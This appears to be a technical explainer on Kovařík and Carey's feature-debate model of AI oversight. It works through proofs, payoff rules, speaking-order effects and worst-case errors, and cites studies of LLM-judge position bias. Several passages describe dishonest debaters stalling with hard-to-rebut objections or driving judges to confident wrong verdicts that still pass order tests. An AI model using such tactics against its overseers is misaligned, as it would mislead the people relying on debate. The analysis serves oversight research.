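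A judge who is sensitive to order does not always favor the first speaker. With a weight of 0.25, the second speaker keeps most of the advantage. A judge who remembered only the last argument about the parcel would give L = 0.18 and U = 0.9, the same values as the judge in feature debate. If the judge is order-independent and both speakers share a pool of features, then L ≤ U, but the inequality can also hold when the judge is sensitive to order.

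## Why a random first speaker makes the range exact

When the debaters choose their answers, they can work out L and U, but they don't know who will speak first, because the coin toss comes later. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are then exactly the numbers from L to U, inclusive. In the parcel example, when both transfers happened, this range runs from 0.18 to 0.9. All answers in the range do equally well on average. A debater who gives the true answer, 0, does worse because it lies outside the range.

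The result depends on the fair coin and on the rule that rewards debaters by distance. Under some other rules, only one or two answers remain optimal.

### The proof

Suppose debater 1 has the higher answer and speaks first. A higher belief never hurts debater 1, and each side can guarantee a result at least as good for itself as L, so best play gives debater 1 the payoff for a belief of L. If it speaks second, it gets the payoff for a belief of U. If debater 1 has the lower answer, it gets the payoff at U when it speaks first and the payoff at L when it speaks second.

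So whichever answer is higher, a fair coin gives debater 1 the payoff at L half the time and the payoff at U half the time. Its expected payoff is

½(|L − a₂| − |L − a₁|) + ½(|U − a₂| − |U − a₁|).

Let h(a) = |L − a| + |U − a|, the total distance from an answer to the two ends of the range. The expected payoff is then ½[h(a₂) − h(a₁)], so each debater wants its own total to be as small as possible. In the parcel debate, the totals are as follows:

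| Answer | Distance to L = 0.18 | Distance to U = 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

The total is the same everywhere in the range, because a step toward one end is an equal step away from the other. Outside the range, a step outward increases both distances. If dist(a) stands for the distance from a to the nearest point of the range, which is 0 for answers inside it, then

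h(a) = (U − L) + 2 × dist(a).

The width U − L cancels when one total is subtracted from the other, which leaves

expected payoff of debater 1 = dist(a₂) − dist(a₁).

Debater 1 has no control over a₂, so the best it can do is make dist(a₁) equal to 0, which any answer in the range does. An answer outside the range makes debater 1 worse off by exactly its distance from the range. The same holds for debater 2, which proves the result. The result also covers debaters who choose their answers at random, since a random choice is optimal exactly when it always lands in the range.

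For example, suppose debater 1, the low side, gives the true answer, 0, and debater 2 answers 0.5. If debater 1 speaks second, the belief ends at 0.18, which is 0.32 from its opponent's answer and 0.18 from its own, so its payoff is 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.14. If it speaks first, the belief ends at 0.9 and its payoff is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. Its average payoff is −0.18, which is the negative of the distance from its answer to the range.

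### Answering without predicting the opponent

Each player's best move here doesn't depend on what the opponent does, because the expected payoff is a term that depends only on a₂ minus a term that depends only on a₁. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, call such payoffs *additively separable*. They prove that in a symmetric zero-sum game with separable payoffs, under mild technical conditions, each player has an action that is best against anything the opponent does.

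The fair coin gives both debaters the same prospects, so the answering phase is symmetric. Symmetry ensures that the value of the game is 0, but it does not guarantee that any single answer is optimal. Rock-paper-scissors is also symmetric, and every fixed choice in it loses to another. Duersch and colleagues show that a finite symmetric zero-sum game has no equilibrium without randomizing exactly when every action loses to another in this way. Feature debate does not have this property, because no answer beats one from the range.

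A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a debate protocol in which following the rules honestly and correctly is a dominant strategy for both debaters. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy had a winning reply, which could depend on that strategy in a complicated way. Feature debate offers something weaker, because every answer in the range, true or false, is a dominant choice in the answering phase if both debaters are sure to argue as well as possible afterwards.

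### A mistake in the published proof

Kovařík and Carey's own proof contains an error that does not affect the result. They begin with the payoff of the debater who speaks second. If this debater defends b and the opponent defends a, they put the payoff at

|a − b| − dist(b).

This is correct whenever b lies in the range, but it can be wrong when b lies outside. For example, when the debater who speaks second defends 0 against 0.5, the published formula gives a payoff of 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32, but the actual payoff is 0.14, as calculated above. If the debater answered 0.18 instead, its payoff would be 0.32, since the belief would end exactly at its answer. The formula therefore gives both answers the same payoff, when in fact answering 0 puts the debater's answer 0.18 away from the judge's belief and lowers its payoff by that amount.

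The formula can also be too low. If the second speaker defends 0.1 against 0, the belief ends at 0.9 and the payoff is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The formula gives 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02.

Kovařík and Carey average over the coin toss and get ½[dist(a₂) − dist(a₁)], which is half the correct amount. For 0 against 0.5, this gives −0.09 instead of −0.18. But halving a number doesn't change its sign, so the same answers are still best and the range is still exact.

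### Best play without a fixed ending

L and U determine the payoffs from best play, but not always the judge's final belief. Suppose both transfers happened and the debaters answer 0.1 and 0. The debater who answered 0.1 gets 0.1 whether the belief ends at 0.18 or 0.9, because above 0.1, raising the belief increases its distance from both answers equally. If the low side opens with the color of the van, the high side has two optimal replies: it can mention a transfer, which brings the belief to U = 0.9, or another irrelevant fact, which leaves the belief at 0.18.

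When both debaters give the same answer, neither has a stake in the argument, so the judge could end at any of the three possible beliefs. The shared answer wins whichever belief the judge reaches. The proof holds in both situations because it compares payoffs and doesn't depend on the judge's exact final belief.

The proof also works if max–min exceeds min–max (L > U), because the coin still makes both values equally likely and swapping them does not change h(a). The optimal answers are therefore all the numbers between the two values, whichever is larger. For the anchored judge who puts a weight of 0.75 on the first argument about the parcel, max–min is 0.675 and min–max is 0.36, so the optimal answers run from 0.36 to 0.675. A debater who answers 0 against 0.5 now gets −0.22 speaking first and −0.5 speaking second. The average, −0.36, is again minus the distance from 0 to the range.

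The proof needs the two debaters to be interchangeable. If debater 1 knew facts that debater 2 did not, the final belief would depend on both who spoke first and who had the higher answer. It could then take four values instead of two, and the simple formula would no longer hold in general.

### When the debaters know the speaking order

The coin must be tossed after the debaters have answered. Karlin and Peres give an example of how much the timing of a coin toss can matter. A fair coin picks one of two payoff tables, and then two players choose their actions. The game is worth 2.5 to the first player if neither player sees the coin, but only 1.5 if both see it, because the second player can use the information to lose less.

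In feature debate, the optimal answers change if the debaters see the coin before they answer. When both answers lie in the range, best play leaves the final belief at the second speaker's answer or beyond it, on the side away from the first speaker's answer. The second speaker therefore gains |a₁ − a₂| and the first speaker loses the same amount. If a fair coin is tossed after they answer, the gain and loss cancel on average, which also explains why all answers in the range tie. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large gain from speaking second as a warning sign about the debate.

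If the order is known in advance, the second speaker wants the two answers far apart and the first speaker wants them close together. If the answers differ, the first speaker would switch to the opponent's answer, and if they are the same, the second speaker would move away. No fixed pair of answers can therefore be an equilibrium, so at least one debater has to randomize.

Kovařík and Carey describe the equilibrium in a footnote. The second speaker answers L or U with equal probability. The first speaker can either answer the midpoint or randomize over answers in the range that average to the midpoint. In the parcel debate, the first speaker can answer 0.54, and the second answers 0.18 or 0.9.

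The footnote gives no payoffs, but they are easy to calculate. Wherever the first speaker's answer falls in the range, its distances to the two ends add up to U − L, so the second speaker gains (U − L)/2 on average. Against an answer of 0.3, for example, the second speaker gains either 0.12 or 0.6, which averages 0.36. The first speaker can't lose more than 0.36 on average if its answers average 0.54. Only the second speaker needs to be unpredictable. If it always answered 0.9, the first speaker could also answer 0.9 and lose nothing.

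Tossing a fair coin before the answering phase would still treat the debaters equally, since each would have the same chance of speaking second. But the debaters would then give the same answers as in a debate with a fixed order. One speaker would always choose an end of the range and could expect to gain 0.36 at the other's expense.

#### A biased coin

Suppose that the coin lands after the answers but is not fair, and that debater 1 speaks second with probability q. For answers in the range, debater 1 gains |a₁ − a₂| with probability q and loses it otherwise, so its expected payoff is

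(2q − 1) × |a₁ − a₂|.

Kovařík and Carey do not cover this case, but its solution follows from the one for a fixed order. If q is above ½, debater 1 wants the answers to be far apart, as a known second speaker would, but has less to gain. It answers L or U with equal probability, while debater 2's answers average to the midpoint. Debater 1's expected gain is (2q − 1)(U − L)/2, which is only 0.0072 in the parcel debate when q = 0.51.

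A small bias therefore hardly changes the payoffs, but it sharply narrows the favored debater's optimal answers. That debater can give any answer from 0.18 to 0.9 at q = 0.5, but only 0.18 or 0.9 at q = 0.51. Real debaters would probably not notice such a small incentive, but any known bias still breaks the tie between all answers in the range.

#### Holding the debate twice

Instead of flipping a coin, a designer could hold every debate twice with the same answers, once in each order, and add up the payoffs. Debater 1 would then get 2 × [dist(a₂) − dist(a₁)], so the optimal answers would be the same as with the coin flip.

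*Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011) describes a similar construction by von Neumann that makes any two-player zero-sum game symmetric. The players play the game twice, switching roles, and each player's payoff is the sum from both games. Random matchups also let one treat many lopsided-looking games as symmetric, as *nash equilibria of symmetric zero sum games* notes.

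In von Neumann's version, a player may choose a different action for each role, so it could not replace the coin. If the debaters could change their answers between the two debates, they would know the speaking order in each and would play hide-and-seek twice. The gains and losses would cancel over the two debates, but the second speaker in each would again answer only L or U.

#### Answers given one after another

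Kovařík and Carey mention a variant in which one debater sees the other's answer before choosing its own. If a fair coin then decides who speaks first, the optimal answers stay the same, because they don't depend on the opponent's answer.

If the speaking order is known, it matters a great deal which debater answers last. If the first speaker answers last, it can copy the opponent's answer and lose nothing. If the second speaker answers last, it can choose whichever end of the range is farther from the opponent's answer. The first speaker's best answer is then 0.54, which loses 0.36. Answering last can therefore fully offset the disadvantage of speaking first.

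The order of answering also matters in a recent model with any number of debaters. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), AI agents announce their answers one at a time, each having heard the earlier ones. If they disagree, they present evidence, and the judge must then pick one of the announced answers. Each agent wants to be chosen, and all agents who gave the winning answer are equally likely to be chosen. Every agent also cares slightly about whether the judge is right.

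Suppose there are two possible answers, the debate is long enough to outweigh the judge's prior, the truth is slightly easier to support, and the agents slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. Sornwanee proves that an even number of agents will then all tell the truth, and an odd number will all give the false answer. An even number can split equally, and in that case the truth wins because it is easier to support. With an odd number, no tie is possible, and the agents' slight preference for a false outcome determines the outcome.

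Feature debate has no such dependence on the number of agents. It always has two debaters, and they care only about the payoffs that the designer sets. Sornwanee takes the agents' aims as given and controls only how they interact with the judge.

### Other ways to pay the debaters

If the designer does set the payoffs, the choice of formula affects which answers are optimal. Kovařík and Carey's formula uses the plain distance between an answer and the final belief. Suppose it used squared distance instead, so that debater 1 got

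(final belief − a₂)² − (final belief − a₁)².

If the answers differ, the debater with the higher answer still wants a higher belief. This payoff also has no flat stretches, so any change in the belief helps one debater and hurts the other, and best play always ends exactly at L or U.

With m for the midpoint of the range, averaging over a fair coin gives debater 1

(a₂ − m)² − (a₁ − m)².

The midpoint is now the only optimal answer. In the parcel debate, the midpoint is 0.54, so a debater who gives the true answer, 0, against an opponent who answers 0.5 gets 0.0016 − 0.2916 = −0.29 on average.

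The two formulas differ because one depends on a median and the other on a mean. When the debaters choose their answers, the final belief is equally likely to be L or U, and each debater tries to give an answer close to it. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that a forecaster minimizes the expected distance from an uncertain quantity by reporting a median, a number with at least half the probability on or below it and at least half on or above it. Reporting the mean minimizes the expected squared distance. Since L and U are equally likely, every number from L to U is a median, but the mean is halfway between them.

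Gneiting warns that the choice between such measures can have odd effects. In one simulation, a statistician knew how a volatile asset price was generated and predicted its mean every day, while a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The pessimist's average distance from the actual price was slightly smaller (0.96 against 0.97), but the statistician's average squared distance was much smaller (5.07 against 7.61). In debate, squaring the distance likewise changes which answer scores best without making the judge any better informed. The midpoint is a compromise between the beliefs that two speaking orders would produce, and it may be far from the truth.

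#### A prize for the winner only

A simpler rule would give 1 to the debater whose answer is closer to the final belief and −1 to the other, or 0 to both in a tie. The debater with the higher answer wins if the final belief is above the midpoint between the answers, so that debater still benefits from raising the belief, and best play can again lead to L or U.

Kovařík and Carey do not analyze this rule, but the range remains exact. If a debater gives an answer in the range and the opponent's answer is higher, the halfway point between them is above L, so the debater wins when the belief ends at L. If the opponent's answer is lower, the halfway point is below U, so the debater wins when the belief ends at U. An answer in the range therefore wins in at least one of the two orders and at least breaks even on average. In both orders, an answer below L loses to L and an answer above U loses to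 U.

With a prize for the winner only, however, an answer outside the range does not always do worse than the opponent's answer. In the parcel debate, the truth breaks even against 0.5, because the halfway point is 0.25 and the belief is equally likely to end at 0.18 or 0.9. Against 0.2, the halfway point is 0.1, and the truth loses whoever speaks first. With plain distances, by contrast, the truth had a lower expected payoff than any answer from the range, whatever the opponent said.

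#### A rule that breaks the proof

Kovařík and Carey also suggest dividing a fixed reward between the debaters in proportion to 1/distance. If debater 1's answer is 0.1 from the final belief and debater 2's is 0.3 away, debater 1 gets three quarters of the reward. They don't work out the consequences, one of which is that a debater may no longer want to push the belief as far as possible, because the debater's share is largest when the belief ends at its answer.

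Suppose both transfers happened and the debaters answer 0.2 and 0. At a belief of 0.18, their distances from the belief are 0.02 and 0.18, so the debater who answered 0.2 gets 90% of the reward. At a belief of 0.9, the distances are 0.7 and 0.9, and that debater's share drops to about 56%. It therefore prefers a belief of 0.18, while its opponent prefers 0.9, where the opponent's share is about 44% instead of 10%. If the debater who answered 0.2 opens with the color of the van, its opponent will report a transfer, even though this moves the belief away from the opponent's own answer. The opponent gains because the reward depends on how the two distances compare, not on its own distance alone.

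With best play, this debate ends at 0.9 whoever speaks first. Under the original payoffs, the same two answers would end at 0.18 if the high side spoke first. L and U no longer determine the payoffs, and the proof fails at its first step.

The shape of the penalty for distance matters here. If each extra unit of distance adds at least as much penalty as the one before, as with plain or squared distance, a higher belief never hurts the high side. If each extra unit adds strictly more, a fair coin makes the midpoint the only optimal answer. If each extra unit adds less than the one before, a debater can benefit from moving the judge away from both answers, because the penalty grows more for the answer that was closer.

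### Simultaneous arguments

Kovařík and Carey argue that an advantage for one speaker is not a direct concern, because a designer can easily randomize the order or have the debaters argue simultaneously. Both methods treat the debaters equally. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous arguments for their experiment because earlier evidence suggested that taking turns could bias judges toward the second speaker. Each debater could read the arguments from previous rounds but not the opponent's argument in the current round.

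Simultaneous arguments and a random speaking order can lead to different beliefs and different answers. In the one-round parcel debate with the answers fixed at 1 and 0, simultaneous arguments lead to an average belief of 81/130, or about 0.62. If the debaters take turns in a random order, the average belief is 0.54, the mean of 0.18 and 0.9. In this case, simultaneous arguments leave the judge further from the truth on average.

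The answers change even more when the debaters can choose them. Suppose one debater answers 0.9 and the other 0.5. The debater who answered 0.9 gets 0.4 if the belief ends at 0.9, and −0.4 if it ends at 0 or 0.18. It therefore wants the judge to hear of exactly one transfer. The table shows how likely that is for each combination of arguments, if a debater who reports a transfer picks one of the two at random:

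| | Low side: a transfer | Low side: an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| High side: a transfer | 1/2 | 1 |
| High side: an irrelevant fact | 1 | 0 |

The 1/2 is the chance that both debaters name the same transfer. If both debaters play optimally, each reports a transfer with probability 2/3, and the judge's belief ends at 0.9 with probability 2/3. The high side can expect 2/3 × 0.4 − 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.13.

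The probabilities are the same for any two different answers from 0.18 to 0.9, so the higher answer always has the advantage. Both debaters therefore have a reason to move up to 0.9, but no further, since the belief never exceeds 0.9. An answer of 0.9 also beats every answer below 0.18. Against the truth, for example, it earns about 0.35 on average. This makes 0.9 the only optimal answer, even though the true answer is 0.

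With a random speaking order, 0.9 was also optimal, but so was 0.18, which is much closer to the truth. The fair coin made the two beliefs equally likely, and the debaters were indifferent between them. When they argue simultaneously, the debaters' own strategies determine the probabilities, and here the higher belief is more likely. If neither transfer happened, the belief ends at 0.1, and if only one did, it ends at 0.9, whether the debaters take turns or argue simultaneously.

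*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) has debaters choose their arguments simultaneously throughout. The judge announces in advance each debater's chance of winning for every pair of arguments. The facts limit which arguments each debater can make, and the debaters then play the resulting zero-sum game. In the main example, two economists each submit four historical cases about the minimum wage, chosen from 200 periods, so the full table of argument pairs has about 65 million rows and as many columns.

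They point out that this format can also represent debates with several rounds if each debater chooses a complete plan, with a reply to everything the opponent might say, instead of a single argument. For feature debate, this conversion would preserve L and U, because a plan can respond to what the opponent says. Debaters who must submit their arguments at the same time can't carry out such a plan. The conversion can also make the game much larger, because the number of complete plans grows very quickly with the length of the debate.

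## How far optimal answers can be from the truth

When both transfers happened, the optimal answers in the one-round parcel debate run from 0.18 to 0.9, while the true answer is 0. The damage depends on which optimal answer wins. Kovařík and Carey judge a debate by the worst debate error that optimal play allows, and prove that the ends of the range determine it. If t is the true answer,

worst debate error = max(|L − t|, |U − t|).

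Both debaters give answers in the range from L to U, so the winning answer also lies in that range. The point in the range farthest from the truth, t, is always L or U, so no optimal answer has a larger error than the farther end. That error can occur, because both debaters may give that end as their answer, and it then wins whatever the judge believes. In the parcel debate, L is 0.18 from the truth and U is 0.9 from it, so the largest error an optimal answer can have is 0.9. The smallest is 0.18, because the truth lies outside the range.

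If the debaters give two different optimal answers, the second speaker's answer always wins, so a coin flip over speaking order determines which answer wins. With answers of 0.18 and 0.9, the average error is 0.54.

### Comparing the two speaking orders

A wide range guarantees a large worst-case error. Wherever the true answer lies, its distances to L and U add up to at least U − L, so the larger of them is at least half the width:

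worst debate error ≥ (U − L)/2.

The two sides are equal only when the truth is halfway between L and U. In the parcel debate, half the width is 0.36, well below the worst error of 0.9.

This inequality lets someone who doesn't know the true answer test a debate by holding it in both speaking orders and distrusting it if the result changes much. Kovařík and Carey base the test on payoffs. Since the second speaker gains |a₁ − a₂| when both answers lie in the range, reversing the order with the same answers changes each debater's payoff by 2 × |a₁ − a₂|. If the change is significant, they write, the debate "is probably far from truth-promoting".

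However, the payoffs don't always show how far apart L and U are. If both debaters answer 0.5, each gets 0 in either order, whatever L and U are. A designer can avoid this problem by assigning the answers 1 and 0. The debater who defends 1 then gets 2b − 1 when the final belief is b, so every change in the belief changes both debaters' payoffs, and best play ends at L in one order and at U in the other. In the parcel debate, that debater gets −0.64 when it speaks first and 0.8 when it speaks second. A designer who can tolerate an error of at most 0.1 can rule out any debate in which the two final beliefs differ by more than 0.2.

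In feature debate, testing the effect of speaking order requires holding the debate again. The judge is order-independent, so showing it the same arguments in a different sequence would change nothing. Tests of AI judges usually just swap the order of two finished answers, which *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes as standard practice. This can expose a judge that favors the answer in a particular position, but it misses any advantage a debater gets from hearing the opponent first.

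Results from real systems also vary by chance, so a tester needs to know how much they change when the order stays the same. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) includes this comparison for AI judges of edited images. Swapping the display order reversed 60.9% of the verdicts from one model, Qwen3.5, while repeating the same request reversed only 10.5%. Order can affect human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

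### How many rounds are enough

Kovařík and Carey prove that N rounds are enough to eliminate the error in feature debate if the true answer depends on at most N features. Each debater has N arguments, so either one can reveal every relevant feature without help. Both the high side and the low side can therefore guarantee that the final belief equals the true answer, regardless of who speaks first, so L = U = t.

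The parcel question depends on two features, so two rounds settle it. The low side reports one transfer in each round, and the high side can't prevent this by talking about the van. One round isn't enough, even though it has two arguments in total, because the high side won't use its argument to report the other transfer.

Kovařík and Carey also prove that when the answer depends on one more feature, N + 1 in total, the debate error in the worst world can be 1, the largest possible. For some questions, the average error over all worlds can be ½, which is no better than always answering ½ to a yes-or-no question.

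Most questions worth debating depend on far more facts than a judge has time to hear, so the guarantee will rarely apply as it stands. For some classes of question, shorter debates still come close to the truth. The rules of debate also matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if one debater can challenge a single step in the other's reasoning, a judge can settle many questions about n bits of data by reading a number of bits that grows only in proportion to log n, nearly all of them from the debate transcript.

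### Questions that are harder to argue from one side

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble in feature debate. They call one kind *unfair* because the true answer takes a longer argument than the false one.

For example, an engineer wants to know whether all ten bolts in a joint are tight. The judge thinks each bolt is equally likely to be tight or loose, independently of the others. All ten are in fact tight, so the true answer is 1. The high side can report one tight bolt per turn, and the low side can talk about the color of the paint. Every unreported bolt halves the judge's belief:

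| Rounds | Final belief, in either order | Debate error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.969 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

In general, the question may be whether all K features are 1, when in fact they all are. If K is greater than N, the final belief after N rounds is 2^−(K−N), regardless of speaking order. Reporting a tight bolt always raises the belief, so the high side reports as many as it can and the low side reports none.

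If any bolt were loose, the low side could prove it with a single argument, and the judge would end at the true answer, 0. The debate therefore fails only in the world where every bolt is tight, which has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024. Averaged over all worlds, the error is below 0.001 even with one round.

With nine rounds, one short of what the bolts require, the error is only ½. For one missing argument to cause a larger error, the judge must consider tight bolts rare. If each bolt had a 0.01 probability of being tight, the belief after nine rounds would be 0.01 and the error 0.99. Kovařík and Carey use the limiting case in their proof. Each feature is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the question is whether N + 1 features are all exactly 1. The judge gives probability 0 to any exact value, so the belief stays at 0 until the debaters reveal the last relevant feature,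 and the error with one argument missing is 1. The world in which this happens has probability 0, so an error of 1 is best read as a limit that ordinary cases can approach.

The error can be just as large when the true answer changes smoothly with every feature instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Suppose the answer is the product of the N + 1 features, each raised to the 99th power. If all the features are 1, the answer is 1. A judge who knows all but one of them expects the answer to be 0.01, so the error is again 0.99.

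### Questions that stay undecided

For other questions, the judge learns nothing until the last relevant fact is revealed. Suppose the engineer asks instead whether the number of loose bolts is odd. As long as the status of one bolt is unknown, that bolt is as likely to change the answer as not, so the judge's belief stays at ½ however many other bolts the debaters report. With ten bolts and at most nine rounds, the debater arguing for the wrong answer can keep the judge's belief at ½ by never mentioning a bolt. L and U are therefore both ½, and ½ is the only optimal answer.

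The true answer is always 0 or 1, so the error is ½ in every world and therefore ½ on average. Kovařík and Carey prove their result about the average error this way.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the debate is for. The judge's belief starts and ends at ½, so the debate wastes time but misleads nobody, and a user could read the ½ as a sign that the debate was too short. In the debate about whether all the bolts are tight, the judge's belief even moves toward the truth, from 0.001 to 0.031 after five rounds. One could measure a debate by how much it improves the judge's belief. Kovařík and Carey instead measure the distance from the truth, which matters more to someone who intends to act on the winning answer.

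### Passing the order test

Both questions about the bolts pass the order test perfectly. All the bolts are tight, but with five rounds the judge gives this a probability of about 0.03, whichever debater speaks first. For the odd-or-even question, the judge's belief is ½ in both orders. A wide range proves that some optimal answer is far from the truth, but a range of zero width doesn't rule out any error, even one close to 1, so passing the test is no evidence that the answer is correct.

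Evaluators of AI judges face the same difficulty. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* uses *consistent accuracy*, which counts a judge as correct only if it identifies the better response in both display orders. This is stricter than requiring agreement between the orders, but the evaluator must already know which response is better, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows that.

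An evaluator without known answers can still discard unstable verdicts. MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots, keeps a winner only if the judge picks it in both orders. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that this rule filters out the instability without resolving it, and leaves fewer pairs with a verdict. The rule also doesn't catch a judge who makes the same mistake in both orders.

A more elaborate filter has the same weakness. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) estimate the risk that a panel of AI judges has reached a wrong verdict. They combine the panel's uncertainty, how far each judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' responses predict, and how much the verdicts shift under changes such as swapping the answers. On five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong for 19% to 37% of items. Among the half that the method rated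 safest, 6% to 24% were still wrong. The method therefore helps decide which verdicts a person should review, but stable and confident verdicts can still be wrong. Ba and colleagues warn that AI judges may share training data and habits, and so agree for the same wrong reason.

### Verdicts that keep flipping

In the fair odd-or-even question, the judge's belief stays at ½. If a "yes" is rare, a judge facing the same kind of question is almost always confident but keeps changing sides. Kovařík and Carey call such debates *unstable*.

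A longer version of the parcel example has four possible transfers between the two offices, each with a probability of 0.01. All four happened, so the parcel is back in A and the true answer is 0. The judge's belief that it is in B depends on how many transfers the debaters have reported:

| Transfers reported | Belief that the parcel is in B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.971 |
| 2 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.990 |
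| 4 | 0 |

These beliefs depend on whether an even or odd number of the unreported transfers happened. With n unreported transfers, the probability of an even number exceeds that of an odd number by 0.98ⁿ, so the probability of an odd number is (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/2, or 0.039 for four transfers. After one report, the parcel is in B if an even number of the other three happened, which has probability (1 + 0.98³)/2 = 0.971. The judge always expects no further transfers, so each report of another one moves the belief almost all the way to the other side.

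In a one-round debate, best play goes as it did with two transfers, so L = 0.039 and U = 0.971. Backward induction gives the values for longer debates:

| Rounds | L | U | Worst debate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A third round makes the worst error slightly larger. When the low side opens, the high side can ensure that the judge learns of exactly one transfer per round. After three rounds, one transfer is still unreported, and the judge is 99% sure of the wrong answer. With a fourth round, the low side can report all four transfers by itself, and the error drops to 0. Here the order test clearly flags every debate that is too short. As transfers become rarer, the one-round range approaches the full interval from 0 to 1.

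### Improbable worlds and wrong priors

All four transfers happen in only one in 100 million cases. A reader of the paper objected that a judge in such an improbable world should be surprised, repeatedly if necessary. On this view, the example reveals no defect in debate, because anyone who reasons from probabilities will be badly wrong on rare occasions.

The original parcel debate supports the objection. With one round, the worst debate error is 0.9 when both transfers happened and 0.1 in the other worlds. Its average over the prior is 0.108. A judge who heard no debate and answered 0.18 would have an average error of 0.295. So even if the worst optimal answer always won, the debate would reduce the average error by almost two thirds.

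This defense depends on the judge having a correct prior. Kovařík and Carey note that the behavior they find in worst-case worlds "might become the norm with a biased judge". In the parcel debate, suppose each transfer really has a probability of 0.9, but the judge still believes it is 0.1. The judge reacts to the evidence as before, so L and U are still 0.18 and 0.9 in the world with both transfers. But the probability of that world rises from 0.01 to 0.81, and the average worst error rises from 0.108 to 0.748. Even if the winning answer in that world averages 0.54, the middle of the range, the average error is 0.456.

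Before the debate, this judge's estimate of the probability that the parcel is in B is exactly right. The parcel ends up in B if exactly one transfer happens, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 under either prior. Even so, the average error without a debate would be 0.295. The judge is mistaken only about the transfers, and the debate turns that mistake into a wrong answer about the parcel. Checking the calibration of a judge's initial answers would therefore not reveal the problem.

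Any method that relies on human feedback has to assume that people are right about something, so debate is not unusual in failing when the judge is arbitrarily mistaken. Experiments can partly answer how much error debate can tolerate. Carro and colleagues had about half the judges begin with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, and they presented every debate with the arguments in both orders. Human judges became more accurate overall, as described earlier, and those who started with less confidence benefited more. When judges instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so hearing from a more capable system was not enough on its own to help.

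After the debate, some judges also answered a related question. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a debate may correct one belief without correcting the broader beliefs that produced it. The experiment also tested people who were wrong about the subject itself, whereas the parcel judge has a correct estimate but wrong expectations about the evidence. An experiment would have to measure those expectations separately to detect the problem.

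### Objections that take longer to answer than to make

A dishonest debater can also exploit the judge's limited patience. A single fact may raise a doubt that takes many facts to remove, and the debate may end before the honest debater has removed it. Kovařík and Carey build such questions by adding an "unlikely problem" and an "equally unlikely fix" to an ordinary question. The true answer becomes 0 if the problem is present without the fix, and is unchanged if both or neither are present.

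Suppose a five-round debate is about whether a joint with three bolts is sound. The joint is sound if all three bolts are tight, and the judge again thinks each is as likely to be tight as loose. All three are in fact tight, so the high side can prove its case with two arguments to spare. Now suppose the joint could also have a crack, which would make it unsound unless a mechanic had completed three separate repairs. The joint does have the crack, but the mechanic has completed all three repairs, so the true answer is still 1.

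As in Kovařík and Carey's construction, the judge gives the crack and each of the repairs a prior probability of 0, so the possibility of a crack does not affect the judge's initial belief. Once the low side reports the crack, the belief falls to 0 and stays there until the high side has reported all three repairs. Answering this one argument takes three of the high side's, which leaves it two for three bolts, and the judge's final belief is ½. If the crack required six repairs, the high side could never report them all, and the final belief would be 0.

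The order test doesn't detect this kind of stalling. The low side can report the crack whether it speaks first or second, and either way the high side has to use three arguments on the repairs, so L and U are equal.

Speaking order matters when the low side has several problems to choose from and each has a quick fix. Suppose the bolts are not in dispute and the joint has two cracks, each made harmless by its own repair. In a one-round debate, if the low side opens with a crack, the high side reports the matching repair and the judge ends at 1, which is correct. If the high side opens, it can report only one repair, so the low side reports the other crack and the judge ends at 0. The range between the two outcomes covers every possible answer. Extra rounds don't help as long as there are more cracks than rounds, because a low side that speaks last can always report a crack whose repair the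 judge hasn't heard about.

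## Questions for which the bounds meet or close in

Debates easily go wrong when the meaning of one fact depends on another, as with the crack and its repair. Kovařík and Carey also study two kinds of question where this problem is absent or limited. If each fact counts for the same amount whatever else the judge knows, L equals U. If each fact matters less than the one before by a known factor, L and U approach the truth as the debate gets longer.

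### Independent evidence

Suppose the question is whether a used car will last another five years. No single feature of the car gives the answer, but many provide evidence, such as mileage and past repairs. Kovařík and Carey assume that the features are *conditionally independent*, meaning that for someone who already knew whether the car would last, learning one feature would give no information about the others. The true answer is the probability that the car will last, given every feature. This probability usually lies strictly between 0 and 1, so even a perfect debate may leave the judge unsure.

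These debates are easiest to follow in *log-odds*. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and higher probabilities have positive log-odds. When the judge learns a feature, Bayes' rule adds this number to the log-odds:

evidence = log(chance of this fact if the car will last / chance of it if the car won't).

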